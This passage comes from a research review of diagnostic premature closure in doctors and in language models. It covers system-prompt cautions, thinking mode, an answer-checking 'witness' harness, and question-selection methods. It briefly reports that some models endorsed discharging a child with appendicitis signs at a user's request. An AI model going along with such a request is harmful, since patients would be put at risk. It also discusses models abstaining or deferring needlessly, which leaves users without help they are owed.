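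But naming the action didn't always work. Both of these models still endorsed the plan to send home the five-year-old with signs of appendicitis, even though the caution included an instruction to recommend immediate care in urgent situations. The user's request for discharge notes evidently had more influence than the caution.

### Better judgement or fewer answers

A model can give fewer false answers just by answering less often, without getting better at recognising questions it shouldn't answer. Suppose a model gets 90% of answerable questions right and picks a wrong option on 70% of unanswerable ones. If it abstained on a random 30% of all questions, its false-answer rate on the unanswerable ones would fall to 49%, almost the same improvement as Handler and colleagues measured. But its accuracy on answerable questions would fall to 63%.

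An evaluator can distinguish selective from random abstention by plotting the rate of false answers on the horizontal axis and accuracy on answerable questions on the vertical axis. A model that abstains only on unanswerable questions moves straight left, while one that abstains at random moves left and down, towards the corner where it answers nothing.

When Handler and colleagues made this plot, the points for four of the five models moved almost straight left. Those models' false answers fell from about 69% to 52%, while their accuracy on answerable questions fell by an average of only 1.0 percentage point. Grok 3 had the largest fall in false answers and would rank first on that measure alone, but it also lost accuracy on answerable questions, so part of its improvement came from a general reluctance to answer.

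Even a move straight to the left doesn't show that the caution improved a model's judgement. The model may already have had little confidence in its answers to the unanswerable questions, and the caution may only have made it withhold them. An evaluator could check this with the confidence scores that Handler and colleagues had the models give with each exam answer. From the baseline run, the evaluator would calculate the number of false answers and the accuracy if the model had abstained whenever its confidence was below 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and so on. These points form a curve. If the result with the caution lies on that curve, the caution only raised the confidence the model needed before answering. If it lies above the curve, the model has become better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

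Either change could protect users, but raising the required confidence further will eventually reduce the number of correct answers, as high penalties for errors did in Mohamadi and colleagues' experiments.

In conversations, the equivalent comparison is between premature answers to underspecified questions and needless deferral on questions with enough context. The average rate of needless deferral was the same with and without the caution, but it counts only replies that asked for clarification or escalated. The caution told models to express uncertainty, so it may have added a needless "I can't be sure" to some direct answers, which this rate would miss. Average scores on the physicians' criteria rose by about 1 to 3 points, so any extra hedging doesn't seem to have made the replies worse overall.

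### Why a caution might work better on a model

A doctor can forget a checklist or click through it without thinking, whereas a model processes its system prompt every time it replies. But the model may still not follow a caution written there. On the MINT benchmark, for example, a medical model answered despite an instruction to wait.

A caution can also change which replies are acceptable. The checklist in the SLOW trial did not, because doctors still needed a correct answer to score. Handler and colleagues' caution required abstaining below a high level of confidence. Moon's experiments suggest that this effect can be strong but crude, since one line about the form of the reply made small open models abstain on most questions, almost regardless of the confidence required.

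The contrast between doctors and models is smaller than it looks, because the researchers measured different things. The checklist trials measured doctors' accuracy on cases that had a right answer. On questions of that kind, the caution didn't help the models either, and most of them became very slightly less accurate. It helped them on questions where every available answer was wrong, which the doctors never faced. A fairer comparison would give doctors some cases with a decisive fact missing, let them reply that they couldn't tell yet, and test whether SLOW made them say so more often.

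### Naming a bias or requiring a step

Written cautions can name an error to avoid or require an action. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested debiasing prompts for several kinds of bias on GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Without these prompts, the models chose the first-listed option in about 78% of multiple-choice opinion questions, compared with 37% expected by chance. The prompts raised a score for ignoring option order by 40.5 percentage points, but lowered accuracy by 4.4 points on judgement problems, such as estimating a number after seeing an irrelevant one.

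These figures compare the debiasing prompts with prompts that encouraged the bias, not with ordinary ones, so part of the 40.5 points may come from harm done by the comparison prompts. The study also used older models and non-medical questions, so it provides only indirect evidence about premature closure. Still, the same approach helped with one bias and backfired on another, so developers can't assume that a warning is harmless.

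One possible reason is that some warnings are easier to act on than others. In a later part of the study, Huang and colleagues used a prompt about option order that told the model to judge each option on its merits regardless of position, which is an instruction it can follow directly. Their prompt about judgement warned that mental shortcuts can lead to errors but gave no method for avoiding them. The scores came from different prompts, so this explanation is only a guess. It fits the other evidence, including the clinicians who learned about biases and then failed to correct their ECG readings, and the models that improved on urgent questions when the caution told them to recommend immediate care.

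For the person with the sore knee, "before giving a dose of any painkiller, ask what other medicines the person takes" gives the model a specific step, whereas "avoid premature closure" only names the error. An evaluator can check the conversation log for that step, but can't tell from the log whether the model "was careful". Specific instructions have the same drawback as a content checklist, because the one about painkillers doesn't help with chest pain and no developer can write one for every complaint.

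A more general instruction would have the model ask for the missing fact most likely to change its advice. This covers more complaints, but it depends on the model correctly identifying that fact. A test of such a prompt should therefore credit only questions about facts that would change the advice.

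## Pauses, longer reasoning and second checks

Ely, Graber and Croskerry's general checklist for doctors includes a diagnostic time-out, which can take several forms. A doctor who suspects reflux in a patient with burning chest pain could spend longer on the case, go back over the evidence for and against reflux, or have a colleague check the diagnosis before the patient goes home. A language model has rough equivalents of all three. It can write more reasoning before it answers, review its own answer, or run inside a harness that holds the answer back until something else has checked it.

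### Telling doctors to slow down

If premature closure comes from fast thinking, doctors who take more time should make fewer errors. Norman, Sherbino and colleagues tested this in *The etiology of diagnostic errors* (2014), telling some second-year residents at three Canadian medical schools to be "careful, thorough, and reflective" and others to answer as quickly as possible. According to a summary of the trial by Norman and colleagues, the residents told to be careful spent 30% longer on each written case but were no more accurate.

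Khan, Mahboob and Ahmad (2022), in *Diagnostic Errors: Association with level of expertise*, got a similar result with 36 fourth-year trainees in maxillofacial surgery in Peshawar. Half had 15 minutes for ten written cases and half had 30, and their error scores didn't differ significantly (p = 0.74). But neither limit put much pressure on the trainees, who spent an average of 52 seconds on each case when they had 15 minutes and 68 seconds when they had 30. In effect, the trial compared about 9 minutes with about 11. With 18 people in each group, it could also have missed a moderate benefit from extra time.

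Experience made more difference than time. In another part of the study, first-year trainees made significantly more errors than fourth-year trainees under the same time limit. This fits Norman's argument in *Dual process models of clinical reasoning* (2024) that errors arise in both fast and slow thinking when doctors can't call on the right knowledge.

### Going back over the evidence

In guided reflection, doctors use the extra time to write down their first diagnosis and the details of the case that support or contradict it. They then do the same for other possible diagnoses, rank all the diagnoses and make a final choice.

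*Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making* (Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth, 2019) reviewed 44 studies of many kinds of intervention, with 4,380 participants in total. Only the studies of reflection were good enough to combine, and they gave an effect size of 0.38 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.52). If that is in standard deviations, as is usual, the average clinician who reflected did better than about 65% of those who didn't.

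A later trial found no benefit from guided reflection. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018) gave 186 students four cases, including appendicitis and colon cancer. Some students wrote down only their first diagnosis, while others went through guided reflection with either two or six alternatives. The final diagnosis was right in 47% of cases without reflection, 42% with two alternatives and 41% with six, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

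The students who reflected had the right diagnosis somewhere in their answers in about 70% of cases, so they often considered it and then chose something else. They changed a wrong diagnosis to the right one in 30 cases and did the reverse in 40. Looking for more alternatives wouldn't have helped when they had already listed the right diagnosis.

Lambe and colleagues suggest that students already reason slowly, so telling them to reflect adds little, and that reflection may help mainly with complex cases. Or the students may not have known enough to choose between the diagnoses they had listed. *Learning to diagnose accurately through virtual patients* also found no added benefit from pauses for reflection, but it measured how well students learned to diagnose, not whether a pause corrected a particular diagnosis.

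The earlier successes are harder to dismiss, but they don't settle the dispute between the intuition and knowledge explanations. Mamede, who defends the knowledge explanation, led three of the five successful trials that Lambe and colleagues cite. In guided reflection, doctors go back to the findings, and they need medical knowledge to decide what those findings support.

### Time-outs in clinics and hospitals

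A doctor who pauses while treating a real patient can order a test or ask another question, but someone working through a written case can't. Several small studies suggest that time-outs prompt doctors to take these steps.

*Implementation of diagnostic pauses in the ambulatory setting* (2018) describes an alert that primary care clinicians got when a patient came back to urgent care within two weeks. The clinicians responded to 82 of 135 alerts, and 13% of the alerts led to new actions. In *iDISCERN, a DIGITAL DIAGNOSTIC TIME-OUT APPLICATION*, Webber, Motta-Calderon and Fausone report that 21 hospital residents completed 84 time-outs, which often led them to order tests or gather more information.

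Nurses can start a time-out too. In *Leveraging diagnostic timeouts to foster interprofessional communication*, Bowen, Demeritt and colleagues (2025) trained nurses on a 48-bed children's unit to do so. The nurses called 13 time-outs in six months. Six of these led to further investigation and two to a higher level of care.

These studies are encouraging because a pause can prevent premature closure only if it uncovers missing facts. But none compared diagnostic accuracy with and without a time-out, and some of the extra tests may have been unnecessary.

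*Diagnostic Reboot* (Walayat, Chaucer and colleagues, 2021) did have a comparison group, but residents used its tool on only seven patients in three months. The leading diagnosis changed in six of the seven, compared with 13 of 25 patients in the previous three months, and the difference wasn't significant after adjustment for age and sex. Some changes were minor, such as from "pneumonia" to "aspiration pneumonia". Each use took about 20 minutes, and residents gave lack of time as their main reason for not using the tool more.

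A much larger study also leaves the question open. Garber, Lam and colleagues, in *An EHR-Integrated Intervention to Prevent Diagnostic Errors in Acute Care*, combined a five-step time-out with a questionnaire for patients and an algorithm that flagged those at high risk. They reviewed 339 hospital cases from before the intervention and 336 from after. Diagnostic errors fell overall, but not significantly. Harmful errors did fall among high-risk patients, but the researchers looked at that group separately only after seeing the data.

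The study can't separate the effect of the time-out from that of the other two components, or the effect of any of them from that of changes in hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic. AHRQ's *Improving the Safety of Diagnosis and Therapy in the Inpatient Setting* reports that the researchers recommend trials in which some units use the intervention and others don't.

Having a second doctor check the diagnosis has even less evidence behind it. In *Local Implementation of a National Diagnostic Cross Check Intervention*, Bond, Barbouche and colleagues trained 11 clinicians to discuss cases with the doctor in charge, often after a patient had suddenly deteriorated. These discussions changed the diagnostic plan in 18% of cases, but the researchers are still studying whether they make diagnosis safer.

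### Thinking mode makes models answer sooner

Thinking mode is a model's closest equivalent to spending longer on a case. In MedEVM, where a model gets one finding at a time and can wait for the next without penalty, thinking mode made premature answers more common. Feng and colleagues ran seven models with thinking mode off and on. In the table, accuracy is the percentage of submitted diagnoses that were right, and guessing would give 10%.

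| Model | Premature answers, off → on (%) | Accuracy, off → on (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99.1 → 99.7 | 10.9 → 11.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.6 → 99.7 | 30.5 → 12.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.3 → 99.6 | 59.2 → 13.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 49.7 → 99.6 | 55.4 → 17.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 41.0 → 94.9 | 70.2 → 37.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.6 → 94.1 | 72.9 → 36.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24.6 → 97.3 | 70.5 → 28.5 |

Imprecise sufficiency points don't explain this. Even with a two-turn margin, at least 85% of answers in thinking mode came too early.

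The jump looks larger than the underlying change in behaviour because a model typically has about 20 chances to answer before the evidence is sufficient. If the chance of answering were the same at each turn, DeepSeek-V4-Flash would need only a 1.4% chance per turn to answer prematurely in 24.6% of cases, and a 16.5% chance to do so in 97.3%. That is still a large increase, but even at the higher rate the model would wait at most turns.

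With thinking mode on, accuracy fell because the models answered when they had fewer findings, and no model reached the sufficiency point in more than 51 of the 1,050 cases. The results therefore don't mean that thinking mode makes a model worse at interpreting evidence.

Feng and colleagues don't establish why the models answered sooner. One possibility is that developers train thinking mode largely on problems, such as those in mathematics, that include all the information needed to solve them, so reasoning should end in an answer. The Qwen models also became almost certain of their leading diagnosis, which was usually wrong. But the researchers measured this certainty after the model had written its reasoning, which may already have named a diagnosis.

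### What longer reasoning can and can't fix

Longer reasoning can't supply a fact that the user left out. If 50 of 1,000 people who send the same message about burning chest pain have a cardiac cause, the model can't tell which 50. Longer reasoning might still lead it to correct a poor estimate of the risk, or to ask whether exertion brings on the pain. A developer who turns on thinking mode should therefore check whether the model asks more useful questions.

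Reasoning for longer may not correct a misleading first impression either. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven models on 30 written business decisions, five for each of six biases. Each decision had two versions, one with a feature that tends to bias people and one without it. For anchoring, the feature was an irrelevant number. The models chose from 7 or 11 options, and Kraishan ran each version ten times at each setting, with reasoning limits of up to 8,192 tokens. The study made a total of 12,350 requests to the models.

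The bias score is the average shift between the two versions as a share of the scale. It runs from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the model shifted in the direction people usually do. The average score for anchoring was 0.163, or about 1.6 steps on an 11-option scale. All seven models showed anchoring, and it was as strong at the highest level of reasoning as with none. Across all six biases, reasoning models weren't significantly more or less biased than comparable models without reasoning.

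But the models reasoned far less than the limits allowed. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 used an average of 620, and GPT-5.1 used about 118 at every setting above zero. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3's thinking model often exceeded the lowest limit, but averaged only about 1,300 to 1,600 tokens. The study therefore provides little evidence about much longer reasoning. Also, an irrelevant number in a business problem is only roughly comparable to a misleading symptom.

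Kraishan also told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This lowered the anchoring score for all five decisions, but by only 0.015 on average, about a tenth of the original effect, and the reduction was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). Anchoring was the only bias that clearly ran in the same direction as in humans. Confirmation bias tended to run in the opposite direction in all seven models, so a list of human biases may be a poor guide to which errors a model will make.

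### A harness that checks the answer before release

MINT delayed answers by withholding the question, and the MedEVM blocking experiment used points, marked in advance, at which the evidence became sufficient. Neither method would work for a chatbot, because the user asks first and nobody has marked those points. Feng and colleagues therefore built EVD-Harness, which is designed to detect, as the case unfolds, when the evidence is sufficient.

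They first prepared a reference collection from published case reports, leaving out any used in the benchmarks. For each report, a language model recorded which diseases were easy to confuse, what they had in common and which finding told them apart. When a new finding arrives, the harness goes through these steps:

1. It adds the finding to a complete record of the patient's evidence.
2. It retrieves notes from the collection on how the candidate diagnoses differ.
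3. The model reads the record and the notes, then either proposes a diagnosis or waits. It sees only its own last two actions, so that a long run of waiting doesn't influence it too much.
4. If the model proposes a diagnosis, a separate call to the same model acts as a "witness". The witness explains which findings favour the diagnosis over its rivals, quotes them, and names any missing information that could change the choice.
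5. The harness checks that each quotation appears word for word in the record. If the witness accepted the diagnosis but a quotation is wrong, the model gets one chance to correct it.
6. The harness releases the diagnosis only if the witness accepted it, found no important gap and supplied valid quotations. Otherwise, it waits for the next finding.

For the man with a fungus ball in his ear, the model might propose trapped fluid after the misleading pressure test. The witness would then have to explain why the findings favoured fluid over a fungus, and could block the diagnosis because no one had yet looked at the material from his ear under a microscope.

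The harness raised accuracy by 12 to 51 percentage points in the five models tested. In the table, an unanswered case counts as an error.

| Model | Accuracy, alone → harness (%) | Premature answers (%) | Never answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 60.9 → 75.6 | 50.2 → 14.9 | 2.7 → 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 42.9 → 68.4 | 22.3 → 17.8 | 39.3 → 1.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9 → 62.9 | 36.0 → 14.4 | 16.4 → 6.0 |
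| Kimi-K2.6 | 60.2 → 78.0 | 49.6 → 20.4 | 5.3 → 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.2 → 85.3 | 11.3 → 10.9 | 59.8 → 8.4 |

The largest gain, 51 points for Claude Opus 4.8, had little to do with premature closure, since the harness hardly changed how often the model answered prematurely. Without the harness, the model gave no answer in 59.8% of cases. Its accuracy on the cases it did answer rose from 85% to 93% with the harness, but even if that accuracy had stayed at 85%, answering more cases would have accounted for about 44 of the 51 points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 25.5 points even though its accuracy on the cases it answered fell from 71% to 69%.

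The harness did more to prevent premature answers from Qwen3.8-27B and Kimi-K2.6. Without it, both answered prematurely in about half of cases and rarely failed to answer, so most of their gains of 15 and 18 points probably came from better-supported diagnoses.

Part of the improvement in Claude Opus 4.8 came from the test format. In a smaller experiment, Feng and colleagues showed it only its last two actions and used the harness's reply format, without giving it notes or a witness. Its accuracy rose from 37.5% to 75.0%. The same changes slightly lowered accuracy in the other four models. Claude Opus 4.8 was also one of the three models that had marked the sufficiency points, which may make its timing look better than it was.

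### Notes do more than the witness

Feng and colleagues removed parts of the harness one at a time on 200 cases to find out which ones mattered. Removing the notes lowered accuracy by 9 to 14.5 percentage points, and removing the witness lowered it by 3.5 to 9. The table shows how often each model answered prematurely with each combination.

| Model | Neither (%) | Witness only (%) | Notes only (%) | Both (%) |
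|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52.5 | 47.0 | 19.5 | 15.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 71.0 | 63.0 | 24.0 | 18.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.5 | 39.5 | 23.0 | 14.5 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 50.5 | 46.5 | 27.0 | 20.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.5 | 9.0 | 18.0 | 15.0 |

For every model except Claude Opus 4.8, the notes alone prevented far more premature answers than the witness alone. The witness alone stopped most of Claude Opus 4.8's premature answers, but the model then left 22% of cases unanswered.

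Randomly chosen pages raised accuracy by only about 1 point, so extra reading material alone wasn't enough to produce the benefit. Pages that resembled the case helped more, and rearranging those pages to show how the candidate diagnoses differed added another 4 to 6 points. This supports the knowledge explanation, because the models were better at waiting when they had information about which findings would distinguish the diseases.

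### Whether the witness is independent

The witness starts with a fresh context, without the reasoning that led to the proposed diagnosis. But it is the same model and has the same gaps in its knowledge. Suppose a model is about to give 100 wrong answers, and a second check has an 80% chance of catching each one. The check would miss 20. If half of the errors came from these shared gaps, it would miss all 50 of those and 10 of the rest, or 60 in total.

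The ablations suggest that shared blind spots are a problem, because most of the models approved many premature diagnoses when they acted as witness without the notes. A test on DiagnosisArena, a set of multiple-choice questions that supply all the facts at once, also suggests this. Feng and colleagues asked each model for six separate answers and took the most common one. Accuracy changed by between −0.5 and +3.9 percentage points compared with a single answer. The vote should have removed many more mistakes if they had varied randomly from one answer to the next.

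The quotation check is more independent because it only compares text. It can catch an invented finding, but it can't determine whether a real finding supports the diagnosis or detect a missing fact. A witness from another developer might miss different errors, but Feng and colleagues didn't test one. They could run both kinds of witness on the same proposals and count the wrong diagnoses each approves.

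A witness also helps only if blocking an answer leads to something better. On DiagnosisArena, removing the witness while keeping the notes raised every model's accuracy by 2 to 8 points. The models would receive no more facts, so blocking an answer left the question unanswered.

### The cost of checking

Feng and colleagues don't report what the harness costs to run, but it can multiply the number of calls. Without the harness, a model that answers at the fifth finding makes five calls. With it, if the model proposes a diagnosis at every turn from the fifth to the twenty-first and the witness accepts only the last, the harness needs at least 21 calls to the model and 17 to the witness. The notes also make each call longer.

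A chatbot conversation usually has far fewer turns, so delay may matter more than computing costs. A developer could reduce the delay by checking only replies that might falsely reassure someone. Advice to call an ambulance should go out immediately, but someone with chest pain can wait a few seconds while the system checks whether it is safe to recommend an antacid.

The developer would also have to change what happens when the witness blocks an answer. In MedEVM, the harness waits and the next finding arrives, but a chatbot user may not know that the model needs more information. The witness already has to name missing information that could change the diagnosis, so the chatbot could ask the user about it, for example whether the pain comes on when they climb stairs.

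## Listing other explanations before answering

A model that isn't considering the heart as a possible cause of chest pain won't ask whether exertion brings the pain on. Doctors keep such alternatives in view by writing a differential, a list of possible diagnoses. They can use the list to choose questions that would distinguish between the diagnoses, or they can write it after settling on one, when it may not change anything. The patient's notes can look the same in both cases.

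### Giving clinicians a list

AHRQ describes two studies that directly compared content and process checklists, the ECG trial by Sibbald and colleagues and a 2013 trial by Shimizu and colleagues. In the 2013 trial, 188 Japanese medical students wrote down the three most likely diagnoses for each of five written cases, then did so again after reading each of two checklists. One was the general checklist by Ely, Graber and Croskerry, and the other listed more than 30 possible causes of the patient's main symptom. The table shows the share of correct diagnoses at each stage.

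| Group | First answer | After one checklist | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (91 students) | 60% | 62% (general) | 67% (content) |
| 2 (97 students) | 53% | 59% (content) | 60% (general) |

The content checklist raised average scores significantly in both groups, from 8.25 to 8.77 out of 15 in group 1 and from 7.21 to 7.96 in group 2. The general checklist made no significant difference when group 1 used it first. All of the content checklist's benefit came from the three harder cases, such as a torn aorta that felt like ordinary back pain. After students read it, their accuracy fell on the two easier cases, a heart problem felt as stomach pain and a bleed around the brain, so the lost accuracy could matter a good deal in practice.

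The trial's design favoured the content checklist because the right diagnosis was on every list, marked both as one not to miss and as one that doctors often miss. The researchers also assigned students by university rather than at random. Everyone wrote three diagnoses from the start, so the trial tested the effect of suggesting diagnoses to students, not the effect of asking them to list possible diagnoses.

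Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, randomly assigned 90 students in Berlin to different instructions for diagnosing six simulated patients with breathlessness. The students chose which of 30 tests to order. One group gave only a final diagnosis, while a second also wrote down and ranked every diagnosis they considered. A third did the same as the second but with a list of 17 diagnoses, which included the right one for half of their cases.

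| Instructions | Accuracy | Tests ordered | Minutes per case | Confidence (10 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis only | 49% | 24.1 | 2:59 | 59 |
| Write own alternatives | 53% | 22.0 | 3:28 | 65 |
| Also given a list with the right diagnosis | 75% | 23.1 | 3:52 | 73 |
| Also given a list without it | 43% | 23.4 | 4:20 | 68 |

Only the list that contained the answer changed accuracy significantly. Students who wrote their own alternatives included the right diagnosis in 69% of cases but chose it in only 53%, so in at least 16% of cases they listed it and chose another. Students in Lambe and colleagues' trial of guided reflection also listed the right diagnosis and then chose a different one.

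The supplied lists didn't lead students to order more tests or more relevant ones, but there was little room for more testing because students already ordered 24 of the 30 tests without a list. The lists seem to have worked by letting students recognise a diagnosis they hadn't thought of. More worryingly, a list without the right diagnosis still made students significantly more confident, perhaps because considering 17 possibilities feels thorough even if all of them are wrong.

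A longer list of possible diagnoses is a poor measure of success. *Teaching heuristics and mnemonics to improve generation of differential diagnoses* reports that a course in memory aids slightly lengthened students' lists, but that isn't evidence that the students chose better diagnoses from them.

A prompt to think of alternatives also takes time. *Investing in the use of a checklist during differential diagnoses consideration* (Chew, van Merrienboer and Durning, 2017) compared 48 final-year students in Malaysia who were taught TWED with 40 who weren't. In a 30-minute script concordance test of ten cases, the two groups had similar median scores, 18.65 and 18.15 out of 30. The TWED group did better on the first five cases (9.15 against 8.18 out of 15) but not on the last five. Some students said they had spent too long on the early cases and rushed the rest. This would explain the pattern,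 but the researchers split the test in half to look for an effect of time pressure, and a trial without a time limit is needed to confirm the result.

### Before or after the first diagnosis

If a list works by directing the doctor's search, it should help more before the doctor favours a diagnosis. In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 297 British GPs to three groups and had them diagnose nine simulated patients. The first group saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking any questions. The second gave a diagnosis, then saw which alternatives their questions hadn't ruled out and could ask more questions. The third, a control group, saw no list.

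Accuracy was 69% with the early list, 65% with the late one and 63% with none. Only the early list did significantly better than no list (odds ratio 1.31, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.66), and the four-point gap between the early and late lists could be due to chance. The early list always contained the right diagnosis, and as in Berlin, it didn't change how much information the doctors gathered.

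Differential generators, which take a patient's details and return possible diagnoses, can't guarantee that the right diagnosis is on the list, and their record is modest. Kostopoulou and colleagues cite a study of two early systems, Iliad and QMR, in which internists' lists included the right diagnosis in 46.4% of difficult cases without the software and 50.8% with it. They also cite a trial in which junior doctors sought and read advice from a newer system, Isabel, only about 2% of the time.

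*Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses* (Hautz, Marcin and colleagues, 2025) tested a later version of Isabel on 1,204 patients in four Swiss emergency departments. The departments alternated between periods with and without the software. Nurses reminded the doctors to consult it after taking the history and examining the patient. Within two weeks, 18% of patients in each group had a sign of a possible diagnostic problem, such as a changed diagnosis or an unplanned return for care (adjusted odds ratio 0.96, 95% confidence interval 0.71 to 1.3).

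This trial is the best evidence on generators in practice, and its result is discouraging. But its outcome measure was crude. In a sample of records, reviewers found a missed chance to make the diagnosis in only 54% of the patients who had the sign it counted. The doctors also saw the suggestions only after finishing the history and examination, so the trial didn't test showing them a list before their first question.

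A wrong suggestion made early can also do great harm. In *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, 92% of medical students in a simulator made the right diagnosis when nobody suggested one. Only 27% did after hearing a wrong diagnosis at the start, and 60% repeated it. A single wrong suggestion is much more dangerous than a list of 17, because a reader of the list can at least see that the question is open.

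### Cases that differ in one finding

A good list of possible explanations won't help a model that gives too little weight to the finding that separates them. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 5,383 pairs of written cases covering 49 diseases. The cases in each pair are nearly identical, but a change to the deciding evidence changes the correct diagnosis.

In both cases of one pair, a 22-year-old smoker has sudden stabbing chest pain, breathlessness, a fast heartbeat and low oxygen, and someone in his family has had a collapsed lung. In the first case, he has had a collapsed lung before, and the right diagnosis is another one. In the second, he has instead had a clot in a deep vein, which points to a clot in the lung. The "bias trap rate" is the share of pairs in which a model wrongly repeats its first diagnosis in the second case, counting only pairs whose first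 case it gets right.

| System | First case right (%) | Both right (%) | Trap rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3 | 15.8 | 51.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6 | 11.0 | 60.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1 | 12.4 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3 | 11.9 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, debating roles | 29.7 | 10.3 | 40.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, checking evidence | 69.5 | 24.2 | 33.8 |

The evidence-checking system in the last row is Chen and colleagues' own. The 17 other systems they tested had trap rates from 37% to 66%. Some of these errors are more defensible than the word "trap" suggests, because Chen and colleagues chose cases in which the source data made the two diseases almost equally likely. A doctor would investigate the young man for both a clot and a collapsed lung. Four physicians judged 96% of a sample of 1,500 pairs to be sound, but the test accepts only one diagnosis, so a model gets no credit for keeping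 the second one open.

Chen and colleagues sorted the errors by what the model's written reasoning did with the deciding finding:

- In "blindness", the reasoning never mentions it. The old clot doesn't come up at all.
- In "underthinking", the reasoning mentions the clot but doesn't use it to compare the two diseases.
- In "overthinking", the reasoning explains the clot away, for instance by inventing a mechanism that makes it fit a collapsed lung.

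For GPT-5, these made up about 35%, 43% and 22% of errors. The paper describes the last two figures as shares of the errors in which the model mentioned the finding, but since the three add up to 100%, they are probably shares of all errors. If so, GPT-5 mentioned the deciding finding in nearly two thirds of the cases it got wrong. GPT-5 also sorted the errors, and human experts checked some of its sorting.

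When several copies of Qwen3-32B debated the case in different medical roles, the trap rate fell slightly, but the system got fewer first cases and fewer complete pairs right. The copies shared the same initial answer, so their agreement added little.

Chen and colleagues got better results with a system that lists five candidates and separately records the patient's findings. It then looks up what would distinguish the candidates and marks down any whose expected findings are missing. The full system also learned from 853 practice cases with known answers, so its overall scores are hard to compare with those of the other models, and the version without practice cases is more informative. When Qwen3-32B got the first case in a pair right, it also got the second right 29% of the time on its own, 36% with the evidence check, and 35% once the researchers added the practice cases. The check therefore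 seems to explain why the model made better use of the deciding finding. This fits the tests of EVD-Harness, in which similar notes helped most models more than a second check did.

### Using the list to choose a question

In MedEinst, the deciding finding is already in the text. MedClarify, the system by Wong and colleagues that picks questions by information gain, uses its differential to look for a finding that is missing. It repeats four steps:

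1. The model lists five candidate diagnoses with a confidence score for each.
2. It writes four questions that each set the leading candidate against one of the others, and a fifth that looks for diseases not on the list.
3. For each question, it imagines a "yes" and a "no", estimates how the scores would change, and asks the question that should reduce the uncertainty most.
4. It updates the scores with the patient's reply. It stops after ten turns, when the leading candidate passes 97%, or when the lead over the runner-up passes 85 percentage points.

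Entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, measures uncertainty, where p is the probability of each candidate explanation. It is zero when one candidate is certain and rises as the probability spreads out. The information gain of a question is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the reply.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a person's chest pain has a 50% chance of being reflux, 25% of being angina and 25% of being a strained muscle. The entropy over these three explanations is 1.5 bits. For simplicity, suppose also that only angina comes on with exertion and only reflux gets worse when the person lies down.

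If the model asks about exertion, there is a 25% chance of a "yes", which would identify angina and reduce the entropy to 0. A "no" would leave reflux at 67% and strain at 33%, with an entropy of 0.92 bits. The gain is 1.5 − (0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 0.92) = 0.81 bits. If the model asks about lying down, there is a 50% chance of a "yes", which would identify reflux and reduce the entropy to 0. A "no" would leave angina and strain equally likely, with an entropy of 1 bit. The gain is 1.5 − (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1) = 1 bit, so the model should ask about lying down.

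MedClarify's formula simplifies the calculation by weighting each reply by one half, however likely it is. The gain for the exertion question then becomes 1.5 − 0.46 = 1.04 bits, narrowly the highest. The full score also rewards questions whose two answers point to unrelated diseases, and questions that keep a wider range of candidates open. If the person says no, reflux leads by 67% to 33%, which is too close for MedClarify to stop, so it could ask about lying down next.

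In this example, the shortcut happens to pick the more useful question. The answer about exertion shows whether the heart is involved, whereas a "no" about lying down would leave a 50% chance of angina. But equal weights will also favour questions with a dramatic answer that almost nobody gives. Weighting by the harm of each mistake, as in the earlier calculation of a question's value, would also choose exertion, but because of the harm that asking about it could prevent.

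Wong and colleagues tested MedClarify on 469 cases with a simulated patient. The model started with only the patient's main symptom and basic details such as age. MedClarify was 26.9 percentage points more accurate than the same model answering immediately, but only 5.7 points more accurate than the same model asking follow-up questions without the selection method. About 21 of the 27 points therefore came from asking follow-up questions. With GPT-5.1 on one of the three sets of cases, the selection method added just 2.3 points.

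The choice of questions mattered more when only one kind of information was missing. When the researchers removed only the imaging results from cases, ordinary follow-up questions raised accuracy by about 1 point, while MedClarify raised it by about 24. But the simulated patient could report what a scan showed, which few people using a chatbot can do. It also answered clearly and never contradicted itself, which Wong and colleagues acknowledge may make the system look better than it would be with real patients.

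In one of the paper's examples, a 50-year-old man has had severe pain in his lower chest for an hour. With ordinary questioning, the model asked ten questions about his heart, lungs and legs and diagnosed a heart problem. MedClarify asked whether the pain spread to his back and whether he had been drinking, and correctly diagnosed acute pancreatitis. The difference matters to the hospital, but for a chatbot user both diagnoses lead to the same advice to get emergency care, which the model could have given before its first question.

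### Whether the list affects the answer

MedClarify is designed to build its questions from the list of explanations. But when a chatbot only adds "other possibilities include angina" to the end of a reply about reflux, that sentence may not have influenced the advice above it.

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) found a correlation of 0.85 between scores for the diagnosis and scores for the reasoning behind it, across 3,033 answers from ten models. The paper concludes that this rules out superficial pattern-matching. But the researchers had asked the models to justify their diagnoses, so a model could have picked the right disease by pattern-matching and then written a good justification for it. The correlation therefore doesn't show that stated reasoning matters.

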